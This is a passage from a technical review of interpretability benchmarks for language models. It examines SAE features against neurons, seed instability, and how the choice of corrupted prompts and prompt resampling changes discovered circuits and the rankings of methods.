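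For the position variable, SAE features beat the full vector on the mean across layers in all four rows that have both, by 7 to 12 points, but lose at the best layer in all four, by 3 to 12 points. Apparently a few layers hold the position with little else mixed in, so swapping the full vector works well there. The mean favors methods that work across many layers. The best-layer score matters more to someone who needs one good place to intervene, but it is the highest of many scores, so luck inflates it. MCQA has only 50 test questions, so gaps of two or three points there are weak evidence that one method is better.

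### SAE features against neurons

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons. Averaged over layers, the results support this in all 16 rows that include both methods. At the best layer, SAE features score one point higher than neurons in three Gemma rows (carry, continent and language).

Neurons lead SAE features by 9 to 14 points on ARC and 6 to 12 on MCQA, but by only 1 to 4 on RAVEL. For countries, SAE features score 49 and 50, about the same as doing nothing, and neurons reach 53. Neither method isolates the country well, so comparing them there doesn't mean much. The Gemma addition results are no more informative. The finding therefore rests mainly on two multiple-choice tasks with the same variables, plus one addition result in Llama.

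MIB's set-up also puts SAEs at a disadvantage to neurons. An SAE never reconstructs a vector exactly, and MIB adds the clean prompt's reconstruction error back in after the swap, so any information about the variable in that error keeps its old value. Neurons have no such error. The comparison is fair if the question is whether SAEs are useful for interventions, but a low score doesn't necessarily show that the dictionary lacks the concept.

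The MIB paper also overstates how poorly SAE features perform. It describes them as the worst method "across the board" apart from the full vector, with MCQA as the exception, but PCA scores lower than SAE features in all six RAVEL rows.

### SAEs on 113 datasets

Four tasks give only limited evidence about SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a hidden vector in Gemma 2 9B. Some probes took a selection of SAE latents as input, while the baselines applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, to the vector itself.

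They then chose, for each dataset, whichever probe did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, this was an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and test performance was slightly worse than when they chose from the baselines alone. SAEs did no better when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. This agrees with MIB's result, although a probe tests only whether information is readable, not whether the model uses it.

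SAE probes can still perform better on individual datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that an earlier positive result for SAE probes, which came from one dataset, may have been one of these exceptions.

The win rate of SAE probes also depends on which words they and the baselines can use. SAE probes that read only the last word beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes won on 19.6% when only they could use every word, and on 8.7% when the baselines could too. The paper gives 60 datasets for this test, but these percentages don't match any whole number of wins out of 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

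Comparing SAEs with each other is harder. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) say that current benchmarks on language models are too noisy to tell improved designs apart, and propose using synthetic data with known features instead.

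*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this noise in *SAEBench*. For four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between the benchmark's scores was a moderate 0.44. For four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, it was 0.08, so the ranking from one score barely predicted the ranking from another.

### Training seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same data, in the same order, learn different features if their starting weights differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the latents of two such SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. ReLU SAEs, an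 older design, were more stable across starting weights than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and got a milder result. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two figures don't contradict each other, because these dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 latents, and the comparison used only the writing directions. Most features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed. The unstable features also covered roughly the same region of the vector space in every run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

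This matters for MIB because its SAE scores come from one trained dictionary per layer. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so averaging over layers doesn't average over seeds. The effect on IIA may be modest, since a mask can select several features that together cover the same region. But trusting RAVEL's gaps of 1 to 4 points without training a few more dictionaries would be optimistic.

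For close comparisons the seed can decide the winner. Chanin trained each of the four similar variants from three seeds and split the variance of each score into parts. Here are the results for probes that use a single latent:

| | 5 datasets | 113 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the SAE variant | 5% | 27% |
| Variance due to the training seed | 71% | 8% |
| Variance between checkpoints of one run | 24% | 65% |
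| Smallest reliable difference in accuracy | 0.035 | 0.004 |

The last row comes from a different test, in which Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with new evaluation seeds. The 113 datasets come from Kantamneni and colleagues. A single latent may do well by chance on one dataset and badly on the next, but much of this variation cancels out over 113 datasets. The larger version also tunes its probes more carefully, so the improvement may not come entirely from the number of datasets.

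Of the 34 scores in that test, nine had a different best variant for each training seed, but Chanin points out that random picks would produce about 13. Another nine had the same best variant for every seed, where chance would give about two. Training more seeds would not remove the differences among these nine scores, because one variant was always best on the scores for rebuilding the hidden vector and another was always best on the 113-dataset score with five latents.

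### Several prompt sets in one score

MIB's IIA also averages over different kinds of counterfactual prompt, so a method can fail completely on one kind without the average showing it. The addition task uses two kinds equally often. One is a random sum. The other keeps the tens digits and changes the carry, as when 11+71 is paired with 17+75.

Suppose a method locates the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry. The second kind of pair would not expose this error. If the clean answer is 92, removing the carry should give 82, and copying the 8 from 11+71=82 also gives 82. On a random pair, copying the tens digit of 30+47=77 into 17+25 gives 72, when the right result is 32. The method would score 100 on the second kind of pair and about 7 on random pairs, where it is right only by coincidence, for an average of around 53.

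Similarly, in Llama, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers when Mueller and colleagues used the pairs that change only the carry, but it failed completely on random pairs. They think it had probably found the tens digit instead. So DAS's score of 54, which ranks it first on Llama addition, is poor evidence that it found a carry or that the model has one.

The position variable has the same weakness. Its three sets of counterfactuals change the order of the options, their letters, or both. A method that copies the counterfactual's whole answer passes only when the order alone changes, and a method that does nothing passes only when the letters alone change. Both methods average 33 across the three sets, and the set that changes both order and letters is the only one that both methods fail.

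RAVEL mixes questions about another attribute with ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. For the country variable in Gemma, DAS does worse with the Wikipedia sentences than with the questions. Mueller and colleagues plot results for some of these prompt sets separately in an appendix, but their main table and the leaderboard give only the average across sets.

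## Changing the corrupted prompts

Patching can detect a component only if its activation differs between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. The choice of corrupted prompts therefore partly defines the task. Two researchers who use the same model, clean prompts and score can end up looking for different circuits if they change different words to make the corrupted prompts.

### Components that do the same on both prompts

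Suppose component u has the same output on both prompts, so that z′(u) = z(u). Exact patching then replaces a value with itself, so the effect is zero. EAP and EAP-IG multiply a gradient by z′(u) − z(u), so their scores are zero too. In a learned mask, α · z(u) + (1 − α) · z′(u) has the same value for every α, so only the penalty affects α, and it pushes α towards zero. All of these methods drop the component, however important it is to the model's output.

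Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names. A model needs something like it to end an IOI sentence with a name. If the corrupted prompt has names in the same places, the head may have the same effect on both prompts, in which case it won't show up in any score. They accept this because they don't count such a head as part of the IOI circuit, but someone who wants to explain everything that leads to "Mary" would want it included.

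In a compiled model, we can see exactly which components patching misses. The program in tracr-xproportion uses one edge from the input to an attention head only for the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so, as Miller and colleagues point out, patching in the value from another input changes nothing, while setting the edge to zero destroys the information. Randomising the position encodings in the corrupted inputs, as Conmy and colleagues describe, exposes such components. Without that step, ACDC misses every part of the circuit that depends on position alone.

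### MIB's eight corrupted versions of an IOI prompt

MIB supplies eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt. In its example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership, the clean prompt ends with "Nick offered a nail to", and the answer is John. S1 and S2 stand for the first and second mention of the subject, Nick, and IO stands for the indirect object, John. All eight versions keep the sentence and change only the names:

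| Version | Names in order | Right answer | Repeated name | Place of its first mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Nick, John, Nick | John | Nick | First |
| ABC | Nick, John, Bob | None | None | – |
| Random names | Max, Fred, Max | Fred | Max | First |
| IO and S1 swapped | John, Nick, Nick | John | Nick | Second |
| S2 replaced by IO | Nick, John, John | Nick | John | Second |
| Both changes | John, Nick, John | Nick | John | First |
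| Random names, IO and S1 swapped | Fred, Max, Max | Fred | Max | Second |
| Random names, S2 replaced by IO | Max, Fred, Fred | Max | Fred | Second |
| Random names, both changes | Fred, Max, Fred | Max | Fred | First |

To output "John", the model has to detect that one name occurs twice and avoid it. Four heads in GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads, make the repeated name less likely. They carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for whether it came first or second.

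ABC removes the repetition, so it reveals how the model detects a repeated name and uses that fact, but not what happens earlier. This kind of transformer reads from left to right, so every activation before "Bob" is identical on the two prompts. The human-found IOI circuit includes previous-token heads, which act on the word after the first "Nick", so ABC gives no evidence that what they do there matters.

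ABC prompts also have no right answer. MIB's general formula subtracts the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer, so the formula alone doesn't specify which name's logit to subtract for ABC.

Replacing the names with random ones has almost the opposite effect. Every name changes but the pattern of repetition stays the same, so a component that carries only the information that the first name is the repeated one has the same output on both prompts and scores zero. That leaves the components that carry the names themselves. The score also changes meaning, because it now compares John with Fred, a name that isn't in the clean sentence. A circuit could therefore score well by copying any name from that sentence. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, where they write that if the corruption puts in a random name, the task is to prefer the right name to a random one, which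 isn't the same as producing the right name.

The swaps separate the position of the repeated name from its identity. Swapping IO and S1 changes only the position, and making both changes alters only the identity. MIB's feature leaderboard uses the three versions that rearrange Nick and John, since its featurizers have to distinguish position from identity. Swapping IO and S1 alone is useless for scoring circuits because the answer is still John. Corrupting the whole model therefore barely changes its score, and the faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero.

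Replacing S2 with IO changes both signals at once and reverses the correct answer. This produces a strong contrast, but a component found this way could carry either signal.

The eight versions amount to six rules because, if the names are random, "Max, Fred, Max" and "Fred, Max, Fred" follow the same rule, and so do "Fred, Max, Max" and "Max, Fred, Fred". The circuit leaderboard uses one of the six, ABC. The original IOI work used a rule outside the six, with three unrelated new names. Zhang and Nanda found that after this very strong corruption, GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of 0.0005, compared with 0.03 after S2 becomes IO.

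### Greater-than, docstring and arithmetic

The usual greater-than corruption changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, so "1732" becomes "1701" and any end year from 02 to 99 is right. This reveals the components that depend on the limit being 32. It can't reveal how the model predicts that two digits come next, because the century and the rest of the sentence stay the same. The corruption's strength also varies with the start year. Going from 1732 to 1701 turns 31 end years from wrong to right, while going from 1702 to 1701 turns only one, so an edge's average score depends on the mix of start years.

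For docstring, Conmy and colleagues replaced the argument names with random words in both the function's definition and its documentation. The code's layout stays the same, so the resulting circuit excludes components that handle only the layout. Two of the eight heads in the human-found circuit have no role on these prompts, and ACDC doesn't return them. Changing the names in only one place might distinguish heads that read the definition from heads that read the documentation.

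MIB has seven corrupted versions of each arithmetic prompt, and its baselines mostly use random operands. In the example, "27 and 64" becomes "42 and 29". Both sums carry a 1 from the ones column, so a component that holds only the carry would score zero on this prompt pair. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums differ in the carry in 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of cases. Averaging over random operands therefore roughly halves a carry component's score, compared with using prompt pairs that always change the carry.

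Another version uses "21 and 60" to change the carry. The answer goes from 91 to 81, so its ones digit stays the same even though the ones digits of both operands change. A third version changes 27 to 47. This leaves the ones column unchanged, so nothing that works only on that column can score above zero.

Even a natural-looking corrupted prompt may not produce the intended behaviour. Qwen answers all of MIB's ordinary MCQA questions correctly, but only 52% of them when random letters label the options. On the other 48%, the corrupted activations come from runs in which the model answers incorrectly.

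### How the order of two methods can change

Changing the corruption rule changes which components there are to find, but the ranking of methods might stay the same if they all gained and lost the same components. Corruption rules also differ in how far they move each activation, which can change the ranking because some methods work better than others when activations change a lot.

Take a small invented model with the output

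tanh(a) + 0.2b

where edge A carries a and edge B carries b. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then flattens out towards 1. On the clean prompt, a and b are both 2. An edge's true effect is the fall in output when that edge alone carries its corrupted value. EAP estimates it by multiplying the change in the value by the slope at the clean point, which is 1 − tanh²(2) = 0.071 for A and 0.2 for B. EAP-IG averages the slope over five points between the two prompts.

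| Corrupted value of a and b | Edge | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 | B | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0 | A | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.776 |
| 0 | B | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

With the mild corruption, B matters more than A, and both methods rank it first. With the strong corruption, A matters more than twice as much as B, but EAP still ranks B first. EAP takes its slopes from the clean prompt, so it ranks B first whatever the corrupted value is, which is wrong for any value between 0 and about 1.01. EAP-IG ranks A and B correctly in both cases, and its scores would approach the true effects with more points.

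A benchmark with the mild rule would report a tie between the two methods, and a benchmark with the strong rule would report a win for EAP-IG. For a full reversal, EAP-IG has to do worse somewhere. Multiplication can bring this about, and attention heads multiply all the time, since they weight each value by how much attention it gets. Add two terms to the output:

g · c + 0.8d

Suppose that g is 1 and c and d are both 2 on the clean prompt, and that a different corruption rule sets all three to 0 and leaves a and b unchanged. Corrupting c alone lowers the output by 2.0, and corrupting d alone lowers it by 1.6. EAP gives these same values. The inputs variant of EAP-IG blends the whole prompt, so g shrinks together with c and averages 0.6 over the five points. EAP-IG therefore gives c a score of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and d a score of 1.6, which ranks them in the wrong order. Both methods are meant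 to estimate the effect of one edge, though one could defend the lower score for c on the grounds that c and g share the credit for a single product.

In this model, on a single clean prompt, EAP-IG ranks higher if the corruption lowers a and b to 0, and EAP ranks higher if it lowers c, d and g. The example proves that the ranking can reverse, but we would need experiments to learn how often it does in real models.

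### Changes in scores

Miller and colleagues repeatedly scored the human-found IOI circuit without changing it. The original score was 87% of the model's logit difference, with everything outside the circuit set to an average over about seven three-name prompts per sentence template. They found that the score rises steadily with the number of prompts in that average and is higher for sentences in which the subject comes first. The score fell when they replaced the average with values from single three-name prompts, but the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes, not edges.

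Some of the settings they tried gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They argue that such a score would have given the original researchers much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

The size of a patching effect can change just as much. Zhang and Nanda compared two kinds of corruption in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one, here the Colosseum. Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to their encodings, with a spread three times that of the encodings themselves. An earlier study using noise had found that MLPs in the early-to-middle layers do most of the recall. Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with token replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times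 higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in a larger model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

### Changes in circuits

The heads detected for IOI also differ between the same two corruptions. Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 in 500 prompts, either by replacing it with IO or by adding noise. They restored one head at a time to its clean value and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table gives the number of heads detected in each main group of the circuit found by humans, under each of two scores.

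| Group (size) | Replacement, probability | Noise, probability | Replacement, logit difference | Noise, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With probability as the score, each corruption detects six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. With the logit difference, the number of heads detected differs between corruptions only for the duplicate-token heads.

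Whether probability can detect a negative name mover depends on the corruption. After token replacement, the right name has a probability of 0.03. Restoring a negative name mover lowers that probability, which can't go below zero, so the measured effect can't be stronger than −0.03. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected because the threshold was −0.027. Noise leaves the right name at 0.13, so the probability can fall further and a negative head is easier to detect. The three-name corruption leaves the probability so little room to fall that it misses both heads, though the logit difference can still detect them.

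Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the right name averages 0.58. Token replacement keeps this pattern but exchanges the two names, while noise splits the attention between them, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference (1.04 of it) after token replacement but only about half (0.49) after noise. Noise also made one head that helps with IOI look harmful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement where it is possible.

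The choice of which words to corrupt can matter more than the kind of corruption. When S2 is corrupted, patching detects at most one of the three name movers in the table. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed S1 and IO, keeping the task, model and patching procedure the same, almost every combination of corruption and score found all three. They suggest that replacing S2 with IO traces which name the answer should be, or where it stands, while changing the first two names but keeping their places traces where the model processes the names themselves.

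Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made corrupted inputs for GPT-2 small at nine noise levels, from 0.01 to 5, and recorded how much the resulting circuits overlap. The overlap was most variable near 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the corruption, but this variation shows only that circuits are harder to reproduce at some noise levels than at others. It doesn't show how much circuits found with weak noise overlap with those found with strong noise.

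They also ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, once with values from the corrupted prompt and once with average values. On subject-verb agreement, the two circuits shared 96% of their combined edges. On greater-than, they shared 57%, with the 16-edge circuit from the corrupted prompts lying entirely inside the 28-edge circuit from the averages.

Circuits also change when the clean prompts change. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared pairs of circuits from two variants of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

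### Changes in the order of methods

Evidence about the order of methods is much thinner. Conmy and colleagues write that circuit methods are "very sensitive to the corrupted distribution", and it would be easy to take this as a finding about different kinds of corrupted prompts. Their clearest example is that ACDC fails on the compiled models with corrupted values and succeeds with zeros. Their systematic comparison also sets corrupted prompts against zeros, and doesn't compare one kind of corrupted prompt with another. These are the edge AUROCs with zeros, beside the method that led with corrupted prompts:

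| What the method optimises | Task | Best with corrupted prompts | ACDC, zeros | SP, zeros | HISP, zeros | Best with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Docstring | ACDC | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 | ACDC |
| KL divergence | Greater-than | ACDC | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 | ACDC |
| KL divergence | IOI | ACDC | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 | HISP |
| Task's own score | Docstring | ACDC | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 | ACDC |
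| Task's own score | Greater-than | SP | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 | HISP |
| Task's own score | IOI | HISP | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 | HISP |

The leader changes in two of the six rows, and both times HISP takes over. I would look at HISP's scores before trusting this.

HISP's scores are suspicious. If we count the two compiled models, seven of its eight scores are the same to three decimal places with zeros as with corrupted prompts. HISP's formula multiplies the gradient by a different quantity in each case, so the switch to zeros may never have been applied to the HISP runs. Without HISP, the only remaining reversal is on IOI with the task's own score, where SP beats ACDC with corrupted prompts (0.707 to 0.589) but loses with zeros (0.393 to 0.447).

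The docstring appendix shows that using zeros can make a single method's results much worse. At the same threshold, ACDC's circuit grows from 98 edges to 177, and its mean logit difference falls from 0.32 to −2.9.

The main results of Miller and colleagues don't show that switching the ablation reverses the ranking of discovery methods. Their IOI scores all belong to one fixed circuit, and their experiment with compiled models ends in a tie. Later work still sometimes treats the reversal as settled. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper behind CircuitKIT, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) state that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking, citing Miller and colleagues.

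The 2023 answer key for the compiled models listed the edges that matter when removed edges are set to zero, but the methods replaced removed edges with corrupted values. Miller and colleagues made a new key using corrupted values and let SP and HISP choose edges instead of whole nodes. ACDC, SP and HISP then recovered both circuits perfectly, so HISP's large lead on tracr-reverse in 2023 came from the way the experiment was set up.

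Scores and circuits change with the rule used to make corrupted prompts. The ranking of circuit methods could plausibly change too, and the invented model above shows how, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published study that ranks several methods on one task under several such rules.

MIB already has most of the material for such a study. Five of its six IOI rules change or remove the right answer, so all five can be used to score circuits. A researcher could run each method with each of the five rules and score every circuit under all five, which gives 25 scores per method and model. The five scores that use the same rule for finding and scoring a circuit would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the rule. The other 20 would show which methods find circuits that also score well under a rule they weren't built with.

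### Matching discovery to evaluation

MIB scores every circuit with corrupted prompts. EAP has a better CMD in every cell when it also searches with corrupted prompts than when it searches with averages. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because the search then resembles the evaluation more closely.

The CPR scores fit that explanation less well. The matching version scores higher in nine of the eleven cells, but on IOI it scores lower for both Qwen (0.26 against 0.71) and Llama (0.85 against 0.98).

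A method that uses no corrupted prompts can never match the corruption used in scoring. Information flow routes (IFR) is the only such method among MIB's baselines, and its CMD is worse than that of EAP-IG-inputs in every cell, usually by a wide margin. But the two have the same AUROC, 0.71, on the small transformer with a known circuit, where scoring doesn't involve corrupting anything. Part of IFR's poor performance on the leaderboard may therefore come from how the leaderboard scores circuits. One artificial model isn't enough to tell how large that part is, and the mismatch is probably not IFR's only problem, since it does worse than random circuits on IOI for Llama (0.83 against 0.74).

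### The case for one fixed rule

Mueller and colleagues have a good reason to consider it crucial that each clean prompt has a fixed corrupted partner. If one team corrupted S2 and another changed all three names, a gap between their methods' scores could come entirely from the prompts. Fixing the pairs prevents this and also removes the noise from drawing new pairs for each entrant.

What it can't do is extend the result to other rules. Méloux and colleagues give a definition that makes this precise. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of patching component e on clean prompt x with corrupted prompt x′. The importance of e is the average of S over all the pairs that the researcher has in mind:

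μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

Changing the rule for x′ changes the set of pairs, and therefore the quantity that every method estimates. Adding more ABC prompts brings an estimate closer to μ(e) for ABC, but not to μ(e) for random names. MIB's private test set has the same limit, because its IOI prompts use new names and objects but still follow the ABC rule.

Whether that limit matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small uses the repetition of a name has already chosen a contrast, and ABC suits it well, so they don't need results under other rules. But a leaderboard is supposed to help people choose a method for their own problem, and they will often use a different kind of corrupted prompt. ABC is only one of many conditions, so the method that wins under it may not be the best one for them.

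Researchers may also have little choice in how they corrupt prompts. Eleven of the thirteen methods in CircuitKIT need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and Seth and colleagues call constructing these pairs the main practical obstacle to using circuit methods on new data. Token replacement needs a substitute of the same length, which many sentences don't allow. MIB has nine kinds of corrupted prompt for MCQA but only four for ARC, because ARC questions share no template in which to swap a noun or a colour.

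The rule for corrupting prompts therefore tends to change with the task. On MIB, moving from IOI to arithmetic changes the task and also replaces corrupted prompts that have no right answer with ones that have a different right answer. If two methods swap ranks between those tasks, either change could be responsible, and the leaderboard doesn't separate their effects.

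## Resampled prompts, rephrased prompts and seeds

Even with the task, corruption rule, model and method fixed, a circuit depends on which prompts the researcher sampled. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much circuits change with the prompts and often found large changes. These results don't settle whether rankings change too, because most of the studies looked at one method at a time.

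### Overlap between circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and SVA in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, each the same size as the original and drawn from it with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

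They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two together. For example, two circuits that have 10 edges each and share 8 have 12 distinct edges between them, so their index is 8/12 = 0.67. The shares of combined edges given in earlier sections are the same measure. The index averaged 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new data and 0.799 for paraphrases.

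| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
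| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean of the cells filled | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the first five cells | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The averages cover different cells because SVA has no paraphrases. On the five cells that have all three figures, the bootstrap average drops to 0.43. The 1.00 for SVA in GPT-2 small comes from circuits with a single edge, where a perfect score is easy to reach.

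The index also falls sharply when very small circuits differ by only a few edges. With the usual settings, EAP-IG's IOI circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama has only seven edges. Two circuits of that size that share five of their seven edges have an index of 5/9 = 0.56.

Circuits from bootstrap resamples agree less than circuits from new data, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompt distribution than to sampling noise. A simpler explanation is that the datasets differed in size or content. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of prompts, and the circuits from new data disagreed on 15%. Resampling alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so I wouldn't treat 0.561 as a general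 estimate of sampling noise.

### Why circuits change with the sample

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on IOI and greater-than. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. EAP's estimates had smaller means and standard deviations, but they varied more relative to their means, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

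Averaging over prompts removes most of this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But the remaining noise still affects which edges near the cutoff a circuit includes. If a circuit keeps 200 edges, and those ranked 190th to 210th have scores within a few percent of each other, which of them it includes is close to random and can change with each resample. Edges far above the cutoff rarely drop out.

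This fits the results Méloux and colleagues got when they varied both the data and the method's settings on the greater-than task. Across 330 circuits in GPT-2 small, 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at least once, but only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most common edge, from one of the last MLPs to the output, appeared in 92%.

Resampling can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Besides the 9.1% of edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign on IOI in GPT-2 small, Nikankin and colleagues found 6.5% on MCQA in Qwen. (They ignored edges with an average score of almost exactly zero.)

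Their filter for edges with unreliable signs raised the validation CPR in all six cells they tested, but in some cells the gain depended on the number of resamples. On MCQA in Qwen, EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.24 without the filter, compared with 1.39 using five resamples, 1.25 using ten and 1.08 using fifteen with the filter. Fifteen resamples should give a more reliable filter than five, so the decline may well be noise, but each figure is a single score without an error bar.

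### Conductance instead of equal weights

Some of the noise comes from the way EAP-IG averages its gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Let a(k) be an edge's value after k steps, and g(k) the slope of the task score with respect to that value. Then, for k = 0, …, K − 1:

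EAP-IG = (a(K) − a(0)) · (1/K) Σ g(k)

CEAP = Σ g(k) · (a(k + 1) − a(k))

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, even though an edge's value may change much more in some steps than in others. A slope only matters to the extent that the value changes while that slope applies, so CEAP weights each slope by how much the value changes in its step.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which this changes the order of two edges. In three steps, it works like this:

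| | Movement in each step | Slope in each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Edge B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of A's movement happens while the slope is zero, so it has no effect on the output. EAP-IG multiplies A's total movement of 5/3 by an average slope of 2/3, gets 1.11, and wrongly ranks A above B. (The paper's own EAP-IG scores are three times as large because of a missing factor of 1/3, but the order is the same.)

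They prove that conductance always orders edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each edge. The proof doesn't extend to products. In the invented model from the previous section, which multiplies c by g, conductance would give c a score of about 1.0 instead of its true effect of 2.0 and still rank it below d.

The proof is about order and doesn't show whether CEAP's circuits also vary less between samples of prompts. Wu and colleagues tested this by taking about 10,000 prompts for each of IOI, greater-than and SVA, drawing four samples of 1,000, and comparing the four resulting circuits. They did this in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, and separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but CEAP didn't consistently rank higher on faithfulness. In GPT-2 XL, it was more faithful on nearly all SVA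 templates, while the results on IOI and greater-than were inconclusive.

### Circuits for different templates

Rewording a prompt can change the circuit much more than resampling does. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to build a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On SVA in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them.

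In one case, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, and their Jaccard index was 0.126. On the teachers prompt, the probability of the right verb form exceeds that of the wrong form by 0.120 in the full model and by 0.072 in the prompt's own circuit. With the senators circuit, the difference is −0.224, so the wrong form is more likely. The teachers circuit transfers fairly well to the senators prompt, where it gives a difference of 0.257, compared with 0.336 for that prompt's own circuit.

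Part of this difference comes from the corrupted prompts, since changing the template often changes the corruption too. For the senators prompt, corruption changes "senators like" to "senator likes" near the start of the sentence. For the teachers prompt, it changes only the last word, "parent", so patching can't detect anything before that word.

The near-zero overlap is compatible with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged scores over a whole dataset before building a circuit, while Wu and colleagues built circuits for single prompts. Suppose template A uses edges 1 and 2, template B uses edges 3 and 4, and each edge scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other. Circuits for one A prompt and one B prompt then share no edges. But in a dataset with equal numbers of A and B prompts, all four edges average 0.5, so a four-edge circuit contains all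 of them. Any other dataset with the same mix gives the same circuit, so the Jaccard index between the two is 1.

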